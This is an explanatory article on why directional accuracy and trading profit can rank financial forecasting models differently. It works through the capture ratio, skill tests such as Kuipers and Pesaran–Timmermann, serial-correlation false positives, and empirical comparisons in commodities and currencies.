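# Why forecast accuracy and trading profit can rank directional forecasts differently

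## What does it mean to judge a directional forecast by its economic value?

A directional forecast predicts whether a price will rise or fall over a stated period, such as the next five minutes or the next trading day. Funds, banks, energy traders and academic researchers make such forecasts for shares, currencies and electricity, often with statistical models that learn from past prices. The forecasts can be scored by accuracy, also called the hit rate, which is the share of them that were right. They can also be scored by what a trader would have earned by acting on them, which economists call their economic value. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation* (Granger and Pesaran, 1996) proposed judging forecasts this way, by their average realised value to the person who has a decision to make. Accuracy and economic value can rank the same models differently.

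Interest in direction comes partly from problems with an older measure, the size of the forecast error. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-maximising firms pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well by the usual error statistics. They found only very weak relationships between those statistics and the profits from the forecasts. A teaching example in The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* shows how this can happen. A quantity rises by 0.5 in every period. Forecast A predicts a fall of 0.5, so its error is 1, while forecast B predicts a rise of 100.5, so its error is 100. A has a much smaller error, but a trader who followed it would bet on a fall and lose every time.

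Models can sometimes predict the direction of a price when they cannot predict its level. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy*, puts the typical directional accuracy of financial forecasts between 55% and 60%. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) reports an average of 50.08% over 54 combinations of model, asset category and horizon, which is about the same as chance. Because the margins over chance are small, how they are measured matters a good deal.

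### From a probability to a profit

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a share will close higher tomorrow than today. Because this is above 50%, the predicted direction is up. The signal strength is the probability the model gives to the direction it predicts, here 60%. If the model had put the probability of a rise at 45%, the predicted direction would be down, with a signal strength of 55%. Hornek, Potenciano Menci and Pavić (2025) point out in *Directional Price Forecasting in the Continuous Intraday Market* that signal strength cannot drop below 50%, because the predicted direction would then flip.

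A trading rule turns the direction into a position. The simplest rule is to buy one share after an "up" forecast (a long position) and to sell one short after a "down" forecast, which means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later, so that a fall in the price brings a profit. The trader closes the position a day later. Jordà and Taylor (2011), in *Performance Evaluation of Zero Net-Investment Strategies*, write the result of such a rule as a product, which for a single share comes to:

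profit = sign(forecast) × price change

The sign is +1 for a predicted rise and −1 for a predicted fall. If the share goes from €100 to €103, a long position earns €3 and a short position loses €3. An invented five-day example is enough to define the other measures.

| Day | Probability of a rise | Forecast | Signal strength | Price change | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | up | 60% | +€3 | +€3 |
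| 2 | 45% | down | 55% | −€1 | +€1 |
| 3 | 70% | up | 70% | +€1 | +€1 |
| 4 | 55% | up | 55% | −€2 | −€2 |
| 5 | 40% | down | 60% | +€1 | −€1 |

Three of the five forecasts were right, an accuracy of 60%. The gross trading profit, before costs, is €2. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices come to €0.10 per trade, the net profit is €1.50.

Perfect-foresight profit is what the same rule would have earned had every forecast been right. Here it is €8, the sum of the absolute price changes. The capture ratio is the gross profit divided by the perfect-foresight profit, or €2 out of €8, which is 25%. Forecasters outside finance use the same measure. *Beyond skill scores* (2020), a study of temperature forecasts in French energy trading, found that forecasts made some weeks ahead delivered 40% of the annual value that a perfect temperature forecast could have provided.

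The Brier score measures the accuracy of the forecast probabilities instead of the directions. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall, so lower is better. Day 1 contributes (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16, and the average over the five days is 0.223, slightly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every day. *Direction-of-Change Forecasts Based on Conditional Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis Dynamics* (Christoffersen, Diebold and colleagues, 2004)
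uses the score to assess forecasts for developed stock markets.

None of these measures accounts for risk. Investors commonly adjust for it with the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. If a strategy returns 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and the risk-free rate is 3%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. Doubling the standard deviation would halve the ratio to 0.25.

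Most published profit figures come from a backtest, a simulation of a trading rule on past data. The €2 above would be a backtest result if the five days were in the past. The main danger in backtests is overfitting, in which a model learns patterns in past data that do not recur in new data. *Reinforcement Learning for Stock Transactions* (Zhou, Stern and Laasri, 2025) gives an extreme example. LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees one after another, predicted the daily direction of Apple shares correctly 92.75% of the time on the data it was trained on, but only 47.93% of the time on new data. Logistic regression, a much simpler model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, learned almost nothing from the training data, so its accuracy fell only from 50.98% to 49.17%.

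The usual remedy for overfitting is regularisation, a constraint or penalty that keeps a model simpler or its forecasts smaller. But there may also be little for the model to learn. A market is efficient when available information yields no abnormal profit after accounting for risk and costs. The closer a market is to being efficient, the less profit even a well-built model can produce.

### The trading rule is part of the score

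If the trader in the example acts only when the signal strength is at least 60%, the same forecasts lead to three trades, on days 1, 3 and 5, and the gross profit rises from €2 to €3. A claim that one model earned more than another is therefore incomplete unless it states the trading rule: which forecasts lead to a trade, how large the position is, at what prices it opens and closes, and what it costs. Researchers have to choose the rule before comparing the models, because someone who tries several rules afterwards can usually find one that suits a favoured model.

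The choice of which positions to allow can change how strategies rank as well as how much they earn. Jordà and Taylor compared four strategies for the currency carry trade, in which a speculator borrows in one currency to invest in another. When they let the speculator stay in cash as well as go long or short, the order of the preferred strategies changed somewhat.

Some forecasters nonetheless see profit as the more objective score. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023), a study of electricity trading, argues that the "best" forecast depends heavily on the statistical measure chosen, while profit is a universal measure that suits forecasts of any kind. Profit does put forecasts on a common scale, in euros, but calculating it requires a trading rule, and the choice of rule is also arbitrary.

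Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, show how much damage that choice can do. They examine a popular test in which a battery owner buys power in the hour with the lowest predicted price and sells it in the hour with the highest. The forecast gives a range of possible prices with their probabilities. The owner sets a maximum buying price near the top of the range for the cheap hour and a minimum selling price near the bottom of the range for the expensive hour. In the version they analyse, either both orders go through or neither does. If the limits are the 90th and 10th percentiles, the forecast is correct, and the two prices are independent, then both orders go through with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

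If the forecaster exaggerates the uncertainty, both limits become looser and the battery trades on more days, but the average profit on each completed trade falls. The worse forecast earns more money overall if the extra trades add more profit than the lower average takes away.

The Brier score is immune to this kind of gaming. If the true probability of a rise is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected score is

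*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *q* equals *p* and nowhere else. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Hirsch and Ziel find that the profit from the battery rule lacks it, and that even a more careful trading strategy, based on a forecast of all the day's prices together, does not guarantee it. A trader who is committed to one rule may not care, because that rule's profit is the thing the trader wants. For anyone who wants to know which model carries more information about prices, it matters a great deal.

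### The forecaster who always says "up"

Accuracy can also mislead because 50% is often the wrong benchmark. According to Crestmont Research's *Percentage Positive and Negative Days Across Various Periods* (2025), the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose on 53.7% of trading days between 1951 and 2024. Someone who predicted a rise every day would therefore have been right about 54% of the time with no skill in timing. The index rose on 59.7% of days in 2019 but only 43.0% in 2022. A model with 57% accuracy is better than a coin toss, but in 2019 it would have been less accurate than predicting a rise every day, and in 2022 no more accurate than predicting a fall every day.

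Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. II*, compared the "always up" forecaster to a stopped clock. Their remedy was to calculate the hit rate separately for rising and falling markets and add the two. (Strictly, they asked whether shares did better than a riskless investment, but the same logic applies.) The "always up" forecaster gets 1 in rising markets and 0 in falling ones, for a total of 1, the score of a worthless forecast. A perfect forecaster gets 2. Henriksson and Merton assume that the chance of being right does not depend on the size of the move. When that assumption fails, accuracy and profit can rank forecasts differently.

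The correction can reveal information that the plain hit rate hides. In *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, Chen (2026) tested several models on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 over the last 800 trading days of the sample, retraining each model daily on earlier data only. LightGBM was right on 52.82% of days, compared with 52.57% for always predicting a rise, a difference of about two days in 800. LightGBM rarely predicted rises and caught only 25% of them, so, working back from Chen's figures, it must have been right on about 84% of the days when the price fell. These two rates add up to roughly 1.09, about three standard errors above the sum of 1 expected from a worthless forecast, which shows that the model had picked up real information.

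The test does not show whether anyone could have made money from that information. Logistic regression reached 71.09% in the same test, which would be remarkably high if a trader could act on it. However, Chen's models use the day's opening price to predict whether the close will be above the *previous* day's close. When the fund opens well above that previous close, "up" is a fairly safe forecast, but a trader who buys at the open has already missed that part of the rise. Chen does not claim that the forecasts would support a trading strategy.

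Profit also needs a baseline. In the five-day example, "always up" and the model were each right on three days and earned a gross €2. Someone who bought once and held would have paid the €0.10 only once and kept €1.90, compared with the model's €1.50. A hit rate above one half does not guarantee a gain either. E*TRADE's *Digging into September*, a broker's commentary, notes that since 1991 the S&P 500 has risen in one more September than it has fallen, but the month's net return is negative because unusually large losses were more common than unusually large gains.

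Two models that forecast the same prices over the same period and feed the same trading rule may rank in a different order by accuracy than by profit. When Hornek and colleagues tested LightGBM and logistic regression on German electricity prices, for example, LightGBM was right more often overall, but logistic regression earned more on the forecasts with the highest signal strength. Such a difference may mean that one model is better at predicting the moves that most affect profit, but it may also result from the trading rule or the prices at which the simulated trades take place.

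It may also be luck. Chen also tested XGBoost, another program built on decision trees. Even with 800 days of forecasts, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy ran from 54.94% to 62.08%, which includes the 61.20% accuracy of the best tree-based model in the test. Trading profit is often even harder to estimate precisely, because a few large moves can determine the total.

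## How can a forecaster be right more often and earn less?

Accuracy gives every forecast the same weight, whereas a trader's gain or loss depends on the size of the price move. Hornek and colleagues illustrate the difference with three trades. A forecaster predicts the direction correctly for moves of €1 and €2 but incorrectly for a move of €10. The forecaster's accuracy is 67%, but a trader who traded one unit on each forecast would have lost €7.

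### Splitting profit into accuracy and size

Some algebra shows how much of a profit comes from being right often and how much from being right on the larger moves. Let *r* be the price change during a trade and |*r*| its size without the sign. Let *h* be 1 if the forecast was right and 0 if it was wrong. A trader who holds one unit gains |*r*| when *h* is 1 and loses |*r*| when *h* is 0, so

gross profit = (2*h* − 1)|*r*|

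Now let *a* be the accuracy, which is the mean of *h*, and let *M* be the mean of |*r*|. By the definition of covariance, the mean of *h*|*r*| is *aM* + Cov(*h*, |*r*|). The average profit per trade is therefore

mean profit = (2*a* − 1)*M* + 2Cov(*h*, |*r*|)

The covariance is positive when the forecaster tends to be right on the larger moves and negative when it tends to be the smaller ones. When the covariance is zero, profit depends only on accuracy and the average size of a move. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of one-unit trades, regardless of how prices behave or which model produced the forecasts.

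In the three-trade example, *M* is €4.33. An accuracy of two thirds would by itself earn €1.44 per trade, but the covariance term subtracts €3.78, leaving a loss of €2.33 per trade, or €7 in all.

*M* is also the average profit under perfect foresight, so dividing the identity by *M* gives the capture ratio:

capture ratio = 2 × size-weighted accuracy − 1

Size-weighted accuracy weights each forecast by the size of the price move. In the example, prices moved by €13 in total and the forecaster predicted the right direction for €3 of that movement, so the size-weighted accuracy is 3/13, or 23%, and the capture ratio is −7/13, or −54%. Before costs, a trader breaks even at a size-weighted accuracy of 50%.

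The break-even point for ordinary accuracy depends on how large the mistakes are. If the average move is *R* when the forecaster is right and *W* when the forecaster is wrong, gains and losses cancel when *aR* = (1 − *a*)*W*, which means

break-even accuracy = *W* / (*R* + *W*)

The three-trade forecaster was right on moves that averaged €1.50 and wrong on a €10 move. A forecaster whose right and wrong calls averaged those amounts would have to be right 87% of the time to avoid a loss.

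A negative covariance can arise even when a model has no flaw. The S&P 500 has risen in more Septembers than it has fallen, but its September losses outweigh its gains, so anyone who bets on a rise every September has a negative covariance.

### Two models that change places

Suppose two models forecast the same ten days. The price moves by €1 on eight days and by €4 on the other two.

| | Model A | Model B |
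|---|---|---|
| Right on the eight €1 moves | 6 | 4 |
| Right on the two €4 moves | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Gross profit | €4 | €8 |
| Size-weighted accuracy | 62.5% | 75% |
| Capture ratio | 25% | 50% |

Model A is right more often, but model B earns twice as much. Both models face the same prices, so *M* is €1.60 for each. A's extra accuracy is worth €0.32 a day, but the covariance term subtracts €0.24 a day from A's profit and adds €0.48 to B's, a difference of €0.72 in B's favour. In general, the less accurate model earns more whenever its covariance advantage exceeds its deficit in accuracy multiplied by *M*.

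Two models make the same profit or loss on days when they predict the same direction, so their ranking depends only on the days when they disagree. Accuracy depends on how many of those days each model gets right, while profit also depends on the size of the moves. Turning a wrong forecast into a right one adds twice the size of the move, because the trader avoids a loss and makes a gain. Model A is right about two more of the €1 moves than B, which is worth €4, and B is right about one more of the €4 moves, which is worth €8, so A is right more often but earns €4 less. A long comparison may also contain less evidence than it seems to, because if two models agree on 90% of 1,000 days, their ranking depends on the other 100.

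Jordà and Taylor give an example in which the signal that gets the direction right less often earns more, even though both signals have the same root-mean-square error, a standard measure of the typical size of forecast errors. A currency returns +2%, +1%, −1% or −2%, each with probability one quarter. Signal A predicts the 1% moves perfectly, but its predictions of the 2% moves include random noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Signal B predicts the 2% moves perfectly and has the same noise on the 1% moves. The root-mean-square error is 7.07 percentage points for both. Signal A gets the direction right 79% of the time and signal B 77%, but A earns an average of 0.66% per period and B earns 1.04%.

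In the identity, A's two extra points of accuracy are worth about 0.06% per period. The covariance term has a much larger effect, lowering A's profit by 0.21% and raising B's by 0.23%. Dividing each forecaster's profit by the average move of 1.5% gives capture ratios of 44% for A and 69% for B.

Accuracy and profit always rank two models the same way if all price moves are the same size. They should also agree, apart from luck, if each model's chance of being right is unrelated to the size of the move. Price moves vary in size, so in practice the profit ranking also depends on whether the models do better on large moves or small ones.

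### Giving each outcome a payoff

One way to account for the size of price moves is to score forecasts by their payoffs instead of counting how many are right. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2011) recommend this in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, building on a loss function that Granger, Pesaran and Skouras proposed. A loss function assigns a number to each possible result of a forecast. Blaskowitz (2009), in *A Forecast Evaluation of PCA-Based Adaptive Forecasting Schemes*, describes a version with separate payoffs for a correct "up", a correct "down", a wrong "up" and a wrong "down". Each payoff can depend on the price before and after the move.

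If the payoff is 1 for a correct forecast, whether up or down, and 0 for a wrong one, the average payoff is the accuracy. If the payoff is instead the size of the price move, positive for a correct forecast and negative for a wrong one, the average is the mean gross profit in the identity. Dividing each price change by the starting price turns the profit into a return, so forecasts for prices on different scales can be compared.

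The payoffs can also be lopsided. Blaskowitz gives the example of a trader who sells put options after an "up" forecast and holds cash after a "down" forecast. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at a fixed price, so its seller collects a fee but can lose a lot if the market drops. A wrong "up" then costs more than a wrong "down". Suppose the seller keeps a €1 fee if the market doesn't fall and loses €4, after the fee, if it does. Selling the option is profitable on average only if the chance of no fall is above 80%. A model that predicts "up" whenever that chance is above 50% would lead this trader into many trades that lose money on average, even if its probabilities were perfectly accurate.

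Granger and Pesaran (1999), in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, analyse decisions with two possible states of the world and two possible actions. They argue for a closer link between the evaluation of forecasts and the decisions people make with them. This is difficult because someone has to specify the payoffs, and those that suit an option seller will not suit a central bank deciding whether to raise interest rates.

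Another advantage of a payoff schedule is that a forecast of an absurd size does no more damage than any other wrong forecast. Blaskowitz shows this with 100 models that predicted a two-year euro swap rate five days ahead. (The swap rate is the fixed interest rate that traders exchange for a floating one.) One model ranked 65th by mean squared error over 80 forecasts, but 4th after Blaskowitz removed the date of one wild forecast from the comparison. It ranked 47th both times by the average cash flow from trading on the forecast directions.

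This robustness applies to extreme forecasts but not to extreme price moves. The cash flow uses only the direction of the forecast but includes the full price change that follows. In the three-trade example, one €10 move turns a €3 gain into a €7 loss. A ranking by profit can therefore depend on one or two days, even when no forecast looks unusual.

### Testing for skill in rising and falling markets

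The best-known tests of directional skill ignore the size of moves and correct instead for the credit that accuracy gives to the "always up" forecaster. Subtracting 1 from Henriksson and Merton's sum of the hit rates in rising and falling markets gives the Kuipers score, which weather forecasters use:

Kuipers score = share of rises predicted + share of falls predicted − 1

A worthless forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Granger and Pesaran linked this score to the market-timing tests used in finance. Jordà and Taylor also use it but call it the Youden index.

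Suppose a market rises on 60% of days. A forecaster who always predicts a rise is right 60% of the time and has a Kuipers score of 0. Another forecaster correctly predicts 50% of the rises and 70% of the falls, so is right 58% of the time but has a Kuipers score of 0.2. Accuracy and the Kuipers score therefore rank the two forecasters in opposite orders, even when the size of the moves is ignored.

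Robert Merton's theory of market timing links the score to economic value. Henriksson and Merton explain that when the two shares add up to 1, the forecast gives an investor no reason to change their beliefs about the market, so the investor would pay nothing for it. A sum above 1 is enough to make the forecast valuable. A forecast with a sum below 1 is also informative, because an investor who noticed the pattern could do the opposite of what the forecaster recommends.

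Their test uses only counts of forecasts and outcomes, so it needs no assumption about the distribution of returns, though it does treat the days as independent. To apply it to model A, suppose that half the moves of each size were rises and half were falls, and that the model predicted four of the five falls, including the €4 fall, and three of the five rises. It must then have predicted a fall six times and been wrong twice. Six "down" forecasts placed at random over the ten days would have had a 55/210, or 26%, chance of catching at least four of the five falls. Model A's 70% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of skill.

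Pesaran and Timmermann's 1992 test starts from accuracy instead. It subtracts the accuracy expected if forecasts and outcomes were unrelated but each kept its own proportion of ups and downs. For the forecaster with 58% accuracy in the market that rises 60% of the time, the expected accuracy is 48.4%, leaving an excess of 9.6 percentage points.

Blaskowitz shows that these measures are close relatives. If *X* is 1 when the forecast is "up" and *Y* is 1 when the price rises, then

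Kuipers score = Cov(*X*, *Y*) / Var(*Y*)

accuracy − expected accuracy = 2Cov(*X*, *Y*)

For models that forecast the same prices, Var(*Y*) is the same, so the Kuipers score and the Pesaran–Timmermann excess must rank them in the same order. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that one model is better. Both measures also give a €1 move the same weight as a €10 move.

The sum of the two shares is a reliable guide to value if, as Henriksson and Merton assume, the size of a move does not affect the chance of forecasting it correctly. That assumption fails in the ten-day example, because A did better on the small moves and B on the large ones.

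### Putting the return into the test

Anatolyev and Gerko (2005), in *A trading approach to testing for predictability*, propose a test based on a trading return. Let *s* be +1 for a "buy" signal and −1 for a "sell" signal. Their excess profitability test starts from

excess profit = mean(*s* × *r*) − mean(*s*) × mean(*r*)

where *r* is now usually a percentage return, though the calculation also works with price changes in euros. The quantity mean(*s* × *r*) is the average profit from following the signals. The product mean(*s*) × mean(*r*) is what a trader would expect to earn by issuing the same proportions of buy and sell signals at random. Someone who always buys has an excess profit of zero, however much the market rises.

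Anatolyev, in *Nonparametric Retrospection and Monitoring of Predictability of Financial Returns*, puts this test and the Pesaran–Timmermann test into one framework. To obtain the test statistic, the researcher multiplies the excess profit by the square root of the number of observations and divides it by the square root of

*V* = (1 − mean(*s*)²) × Var(*r*) − 2 × mean(*s*) × Cov(*s*, *r*²)

Replacing each return with its sign, +1 or −1, turns the result into the Pesaran–Timmermann statistic. The two tests therefore differ only in whether they use the size of each return.

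In the ten-day example, suppose model B predicted three of the five rises and three of the five falls. The measures are then as follows.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Kuipers score | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Pesaran–Timmermann statistic | 1.29 | 0.63 |
| Excess profit per day | €0.40 | €0.80 |
| Anatolyev–Gerko statistic | 0.75 | 1.26 |

Model A does better on the measures that ignore size, and model B does better on those that include it. None of the test statistics reaches 1.645, the usual threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, though that threshold is only approximate for so few observations. Ten days are too few to show that either model has skill, let alone which one is better.

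The two tests also have different null hypotheses, the claims a researcher tries to reject. Pesaran and Timmermann's null is that past information does not help predict the *sign* of the return, while Anatolyev and Gerko's is that it does not help predict the *average* return. Anatolyev cites a 2006 result by Christoffersen and Diebold that the sign can be predictable when the average is not, if volatility changes predictably.

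Suppose a share has an expected return of 0.05% every day, with a standard deviation of 0.5% on calm days and 2% on turbulent days. If returns are normally distributed, the share rises on 54% of calm days but only 51% of turbulent ones. Suppose also that half the days are calm, and that a forecaster who can recognise them predicts "up" on calm days and "down" on turbulent days. The forecasts have a Kuipers score of about 0.03, so with enough data the Pesaran–Timmermann test would detect their skill. But the expected return is the same on both kinds of day, so the gains from buying on calm days and the losses from selling on turbulent days cancel out on average, and the excess profit is zero. The forecasts satisfy Henriksson and Merton's condition but violate their assumption about size, because the forecaster is right more often when the moves are small.

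When their assumption does hold, a higher Kuipers score always means a higher expected excess profit. If *q* is the share of days on which the price rises, and *U* and *D* are the average sizes of a rise and a fall, then

expected excess profit = 2*q*(1 − *q*)(*U* + *D*) × Kuipers score

The score's multiplier depends on the market, not the model. In the ten-day example it is €1.60, so the formula would give A an excess profit of €0.64 a day and B €0.32. A actually earned an excess of €0.40 a day and B €0.80, because the models' success depended on the size of the move.

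Using the size of returns as well as their direction can also make real predictability easier to detect. Anatolyev simulated returns that depended partly on the previous period's return and applied versions of both tests designed to track predictability over time. The excess profitability version detected the pattern more often. This result may not hold in every market, because a few extreme returns can make an average profit very noisy.

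Some users have only an "up" or "down" forecast but still care about the size of the return. *Categorical Forecasts and Non-Categorical Loss Functions* (2020) introduces a test for this situation and applies it to exchange-rate forecasts from a survey of economists. *Assessing the accuracy of directional forecasts* (Bürgi, 2025) adds a test for cases in which mistakes about extreme events are especially costly. Survey forecasts of the euro–dollar exchange rate were profitable and accurate in some cases under Bürgi's new tests, but they did not beat a simple time-series model, so passing a test against chance is weak evidence that a forecast is worth paying for.

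None of these statistics accounts for trading costs or risk unless the researcher builds them into the payoffs. They also don't reflect the strength of a forecast, so a 51% forecast and a 90% forecast count equally if they point the same way.

### Why runs of rises and falls produce false positives

The usual tests of directional skill treat each observation as independent evidence. This is a mistake when both the forecasts and the outcomes are serially correlated, meaning that each value tends to resemble the ones before it. Suppose a model predicts "up" for two weeks at a time and the market also tends to move in long runs. If a run of "up" forecasts happens to coincide with a run of rises, the tests count one coincidence as many independent successes.

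*Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation* (Blaskowitz and Herwartz, 2014) shows that three common tests detect skill too often when there is none and the data are serially correlated. The tests are the chi-squared test of independence, Fisher's exact test (which Henriksson and Merton's procedure resembles) and the Pesaran–Timmermann test. Each of the detailed simulations in Blaskowitz's thesis generated two unrelated series, one as the forecasts and the other as the outcomes, and recorded only whether each value was above zero. A test at the 5% level should find a relationship in about 5% of these simulations.

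| Number of observations | Chi-squared, no serial correlation | Chi-squared, correlation 0.5 | Chi-squared, correlation 0.8 | Bootstrap, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5% | 8.1% | 15.5% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 8.1% | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 8.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |

The correlations are between consecutive values of the underlying series. At a correlation of 0.8, the chi-squared test detects skill that does not exist almost a quarter of the time, and more data does not lower that rate. The Pesaran–Timmermann test has the same false-positive rate, 24.2%, with 1,000 observations, and Fisher's test has a rate of 25.7%.

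The size of the problem follows from a formula. When forecasts and outcomes are unrelated, serial correlation multiplies the variance of their estimated covariance, in large samples, by

1 + 2 × the sum over all lags *k* of ρ<sub>X</sub>(*k*) × ρ<sub>Y</sub>(*k*)

where ρ<sub>X</sub>(*k*) is the correlation between forecast directions *k* periods apart and ρ<sub>Y</sub>(*k*) is the same for the outcomes. In the simulations with a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is about 2.7, so 1,000 observations contain only as much information as about 370 independent ones. A test that ignores this would give false positives about 23% of the time, close to the simulated rate. The formula also shows that both series have to be serially correlated for the problem to arise. If either has no serial correlation, every product in the sum is zero.

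Overlapping forecasts often cause this problem. In Blaskowitz's data on the two-year swap rate, the direction of the one-day change had almost no correlation with the direction the day before (−0.04). The correlation was 0.61 for five-day changes measured every day, because consecutive changes share four days, and 0.80 for fifteen-day changes. Average trading profits need a similar adjustment when one trade opens before the previous one closes.

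Blaskowitz and Herwartz's remedy is a bootstrap, which estimates the role of chance by resampling the data. In the version used for the table, the researcher cuts the forecasts into blocks of consecutive observations and draws blocks at random to pair with the original outcomes. This preserves the runs within each block but breaks any real connection between forecasts and outcomes. If random pairings often produce a covariance as large as the observed one, the evidence of skill is weak. In small samples, however, the bootstrap is more likely to miss real skill. In one simulation with 50 observations and a strong real relationship, it detected the relationship 63% of the time, compared with 82% for the chi-squared test after correcting for that test's excess of false positives. Bürgi proposes another test for small samples with serial dependence, which achieves a better balance between false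 positives and missed skill in simulations.

The correction can change whether real forecasts show evidence of skill. Blaskowitz examined 50 forecasts of whether Norway's OBX share index would rise over the next three months. The share of rises predicted correctly plus the share of falls predicted correctly was 1.31, well above the worthless forecaster's 1. The chi-squared and Pesaran–Timmermann tests both rejected the absence of skill at the 3% level, but the bootstrap did not reject it even at the 20% level. For six-month forecasts of the same index, the sum was 1.60, and the bootstrap rejected the absence of skill at the 4% level.

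## How well have accuracy and profit agreed in past forecast comparisons?

Smaller forecast errors have usually been a poor guide to profit. Directional accuracy has been a better guide in the few studies that measured both, though a forecaster who predicts direction more accurately can still earn less. The evidence comes from interest rates, farm commodities, currencies, shares and electricity.

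Many of these studies report a correlation between a forecast's score and the profit from trading on it. A correlation near −1 for an error measure, or near +1 for directional accuracy, means that forecasts with better scores earned more. A correlation near zero means that the score is little help in predicting profit.

### Interest rates, corn, soybeans and hogs

Agricultural economists were comparing forecasts on both accuracy and profit by the early 1980s. In 1983 Brandt and Bessler calculated the returns from hedging with seven forecasts of hog prices, and discussed how ranking the forecasts by profit differed from ranking by mean squared error. Boothe and Glassman (1987) made the same comparison for currencies in *Comparing exchange rate forecasting models: Accuracy versus profitability*.

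Leitch and Tanner found a weak link between error and profit in forecasts of the interest rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, note that the correlation often had the wrong sign, meaning that larger errors went with higher profits. But directional accuracy was significantly correlated with profit.

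Dorfman and McIntosh then worked out what a given level of directional accuracy would have been worth in the corn and soybean futures markets. They took a year of actual daily prices and generated artificial forecasts that were right with a fixed probability, repeating the exercise 5,000 times for each level of accuracy. The simulated trader held one contract, long or short, and paid $50 per round trip whenever the forecast changed direction. These are their values for 1988, for a trader who cares very little about risk:

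| Directional accuracy | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$6,181 | −$6,280 |
| 55% | −$1,699 | $6,421 |
| 60% | $2,503 | $18,775 |
| 100% | $36,975 | $120,361 |

The loss at 50% accuracy is almost entirely trading costs. Random forecasts change direction on about half of the 250 trading days, and 125 round trips at $50 come to $6,250. Above 50%, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds about $870 a year in corn and $2,500 in soybeans, where daily price moves were larger in dollar terms. By interpolation, the trader breaks even at about 57% accuracy in corn and 52.5% in soybeans.

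Profit rises steadily with accuracy because the simulation assigns correct forecasts at random to large and small moves, so the covariance between being right and the size of the move averages zero. Even in this simulation, accuracy predicts only the average profit. The published values imply that a soybean forecaster with 55% accuracy earned about $6,500 a year on average, with a standard deviation of about $11,500. If profits are normally distributed, that forecaster would lose money in almost three years out of ten.

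Dorfman and McIntosh compared accuracy and profit as ways to choose among real hog-price forecasts from a structural economic model, a time-series model and experts at the University of Missouri. Every quarter from 1977 to 1992, a simulated trader chose one of the three forecasts by its record over the previous four quarters and traded one contract in the predicted direction, paying $50 per round trip. The trader earned an average of $341 a quarter when choosing the forecast with the smallest mean squared error and $669 when choosing the one with the highest past profit.

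Buyers of forecasts often face this kind of choice, and past profit was the better guide. But the evidence is thin, because the gap between the two methods is $328 and each average has a standard error of roughly $260, based on 64 quarters of profits with a standard deviation of $2,000 to $2,200. Dorfman and McIntosh also tried choosing by past profit with a deduction for risk, which earned between $669 and $911, depending on the trader's assumed dislike of risk.

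### Currencies

The usual benchmark for exchange rate forecasts is the random walk, which in its simplest form predicts that tomorrow's rate will equal today's. Economic models have often failed to beat it. In *Can exchange rate models outperform the random walk?*, Moosa and Burns (2015) attribute this to researchers judging the models by measures that depend only on the size of the error. A forecast of no change can have a very small error, but it gives a trader no direction to bet on. A model with larger errors could therefore rank below the random walk on these measures and still be the only one of the two that earns a profit.

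*The performance of exchange rate forecasting models* makes the related objection that statistical criteria leave out market timing. The study therefore evaluates four models of the Canadian dollar and the West German mark, both against the US dollar, with a regression test that includes market timing.

Moosa and Vaz (2015) made the most direct comparison of error size and directional accuracy in *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*. They estimated three models for 45 currency pairs, one based on money supplies and related economic variables, one on differences in price levels between countries, and one on the exchange rate's own past. Profit was more strongly correlated with directional accuracy than with error size, as Leitch and Tanner had found for interest rates.

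Moosa and Vaz also show that predicting the direction correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable currency trade. Interest payments are one reason. Suppose a trader borrows at 1% in one currency and lends at 5% in another, expecting the second currency to rise. If it falls by 2% over the year, the forecast was wrong but the trader still gains about 2%. A trader who correctly predicts the fall and takes the opposite position loses about 2%. A study that leaves out interest can therefore count a losing currency trade as a profitable one.

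Costantini, Crespo Cuaresma and Hlouskova (2016), in *Forecasting Errors, Directional Accuracy and Profitability of Currency Trading*, scored forecasts of the euro–dollar rate by error, direction and trading profit. The forecasts came from models with several economic variables and from combinations of those models. Some forecasts in a large set will look good by chance, so they used statistical tests that account for this. Combining forecasts helped to beat the benchmark trading strategies, particularly when the combination drew on the main patterns the forecasts shared. However, the extra return was limited relative to its variability, so forecasts can improve on a benchmark by several measures and still offer a trader only a modest reward for the risk.

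### Shares

*Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (Serafin and Nitka, 2025) cites a 2012 paper on share returns, Cenesizoglu and Timmermann's *Do return prediction models add economic value?*, to support the view that error measures and economic measures often disagree. A later forecasting competition provides a large live test of this view.

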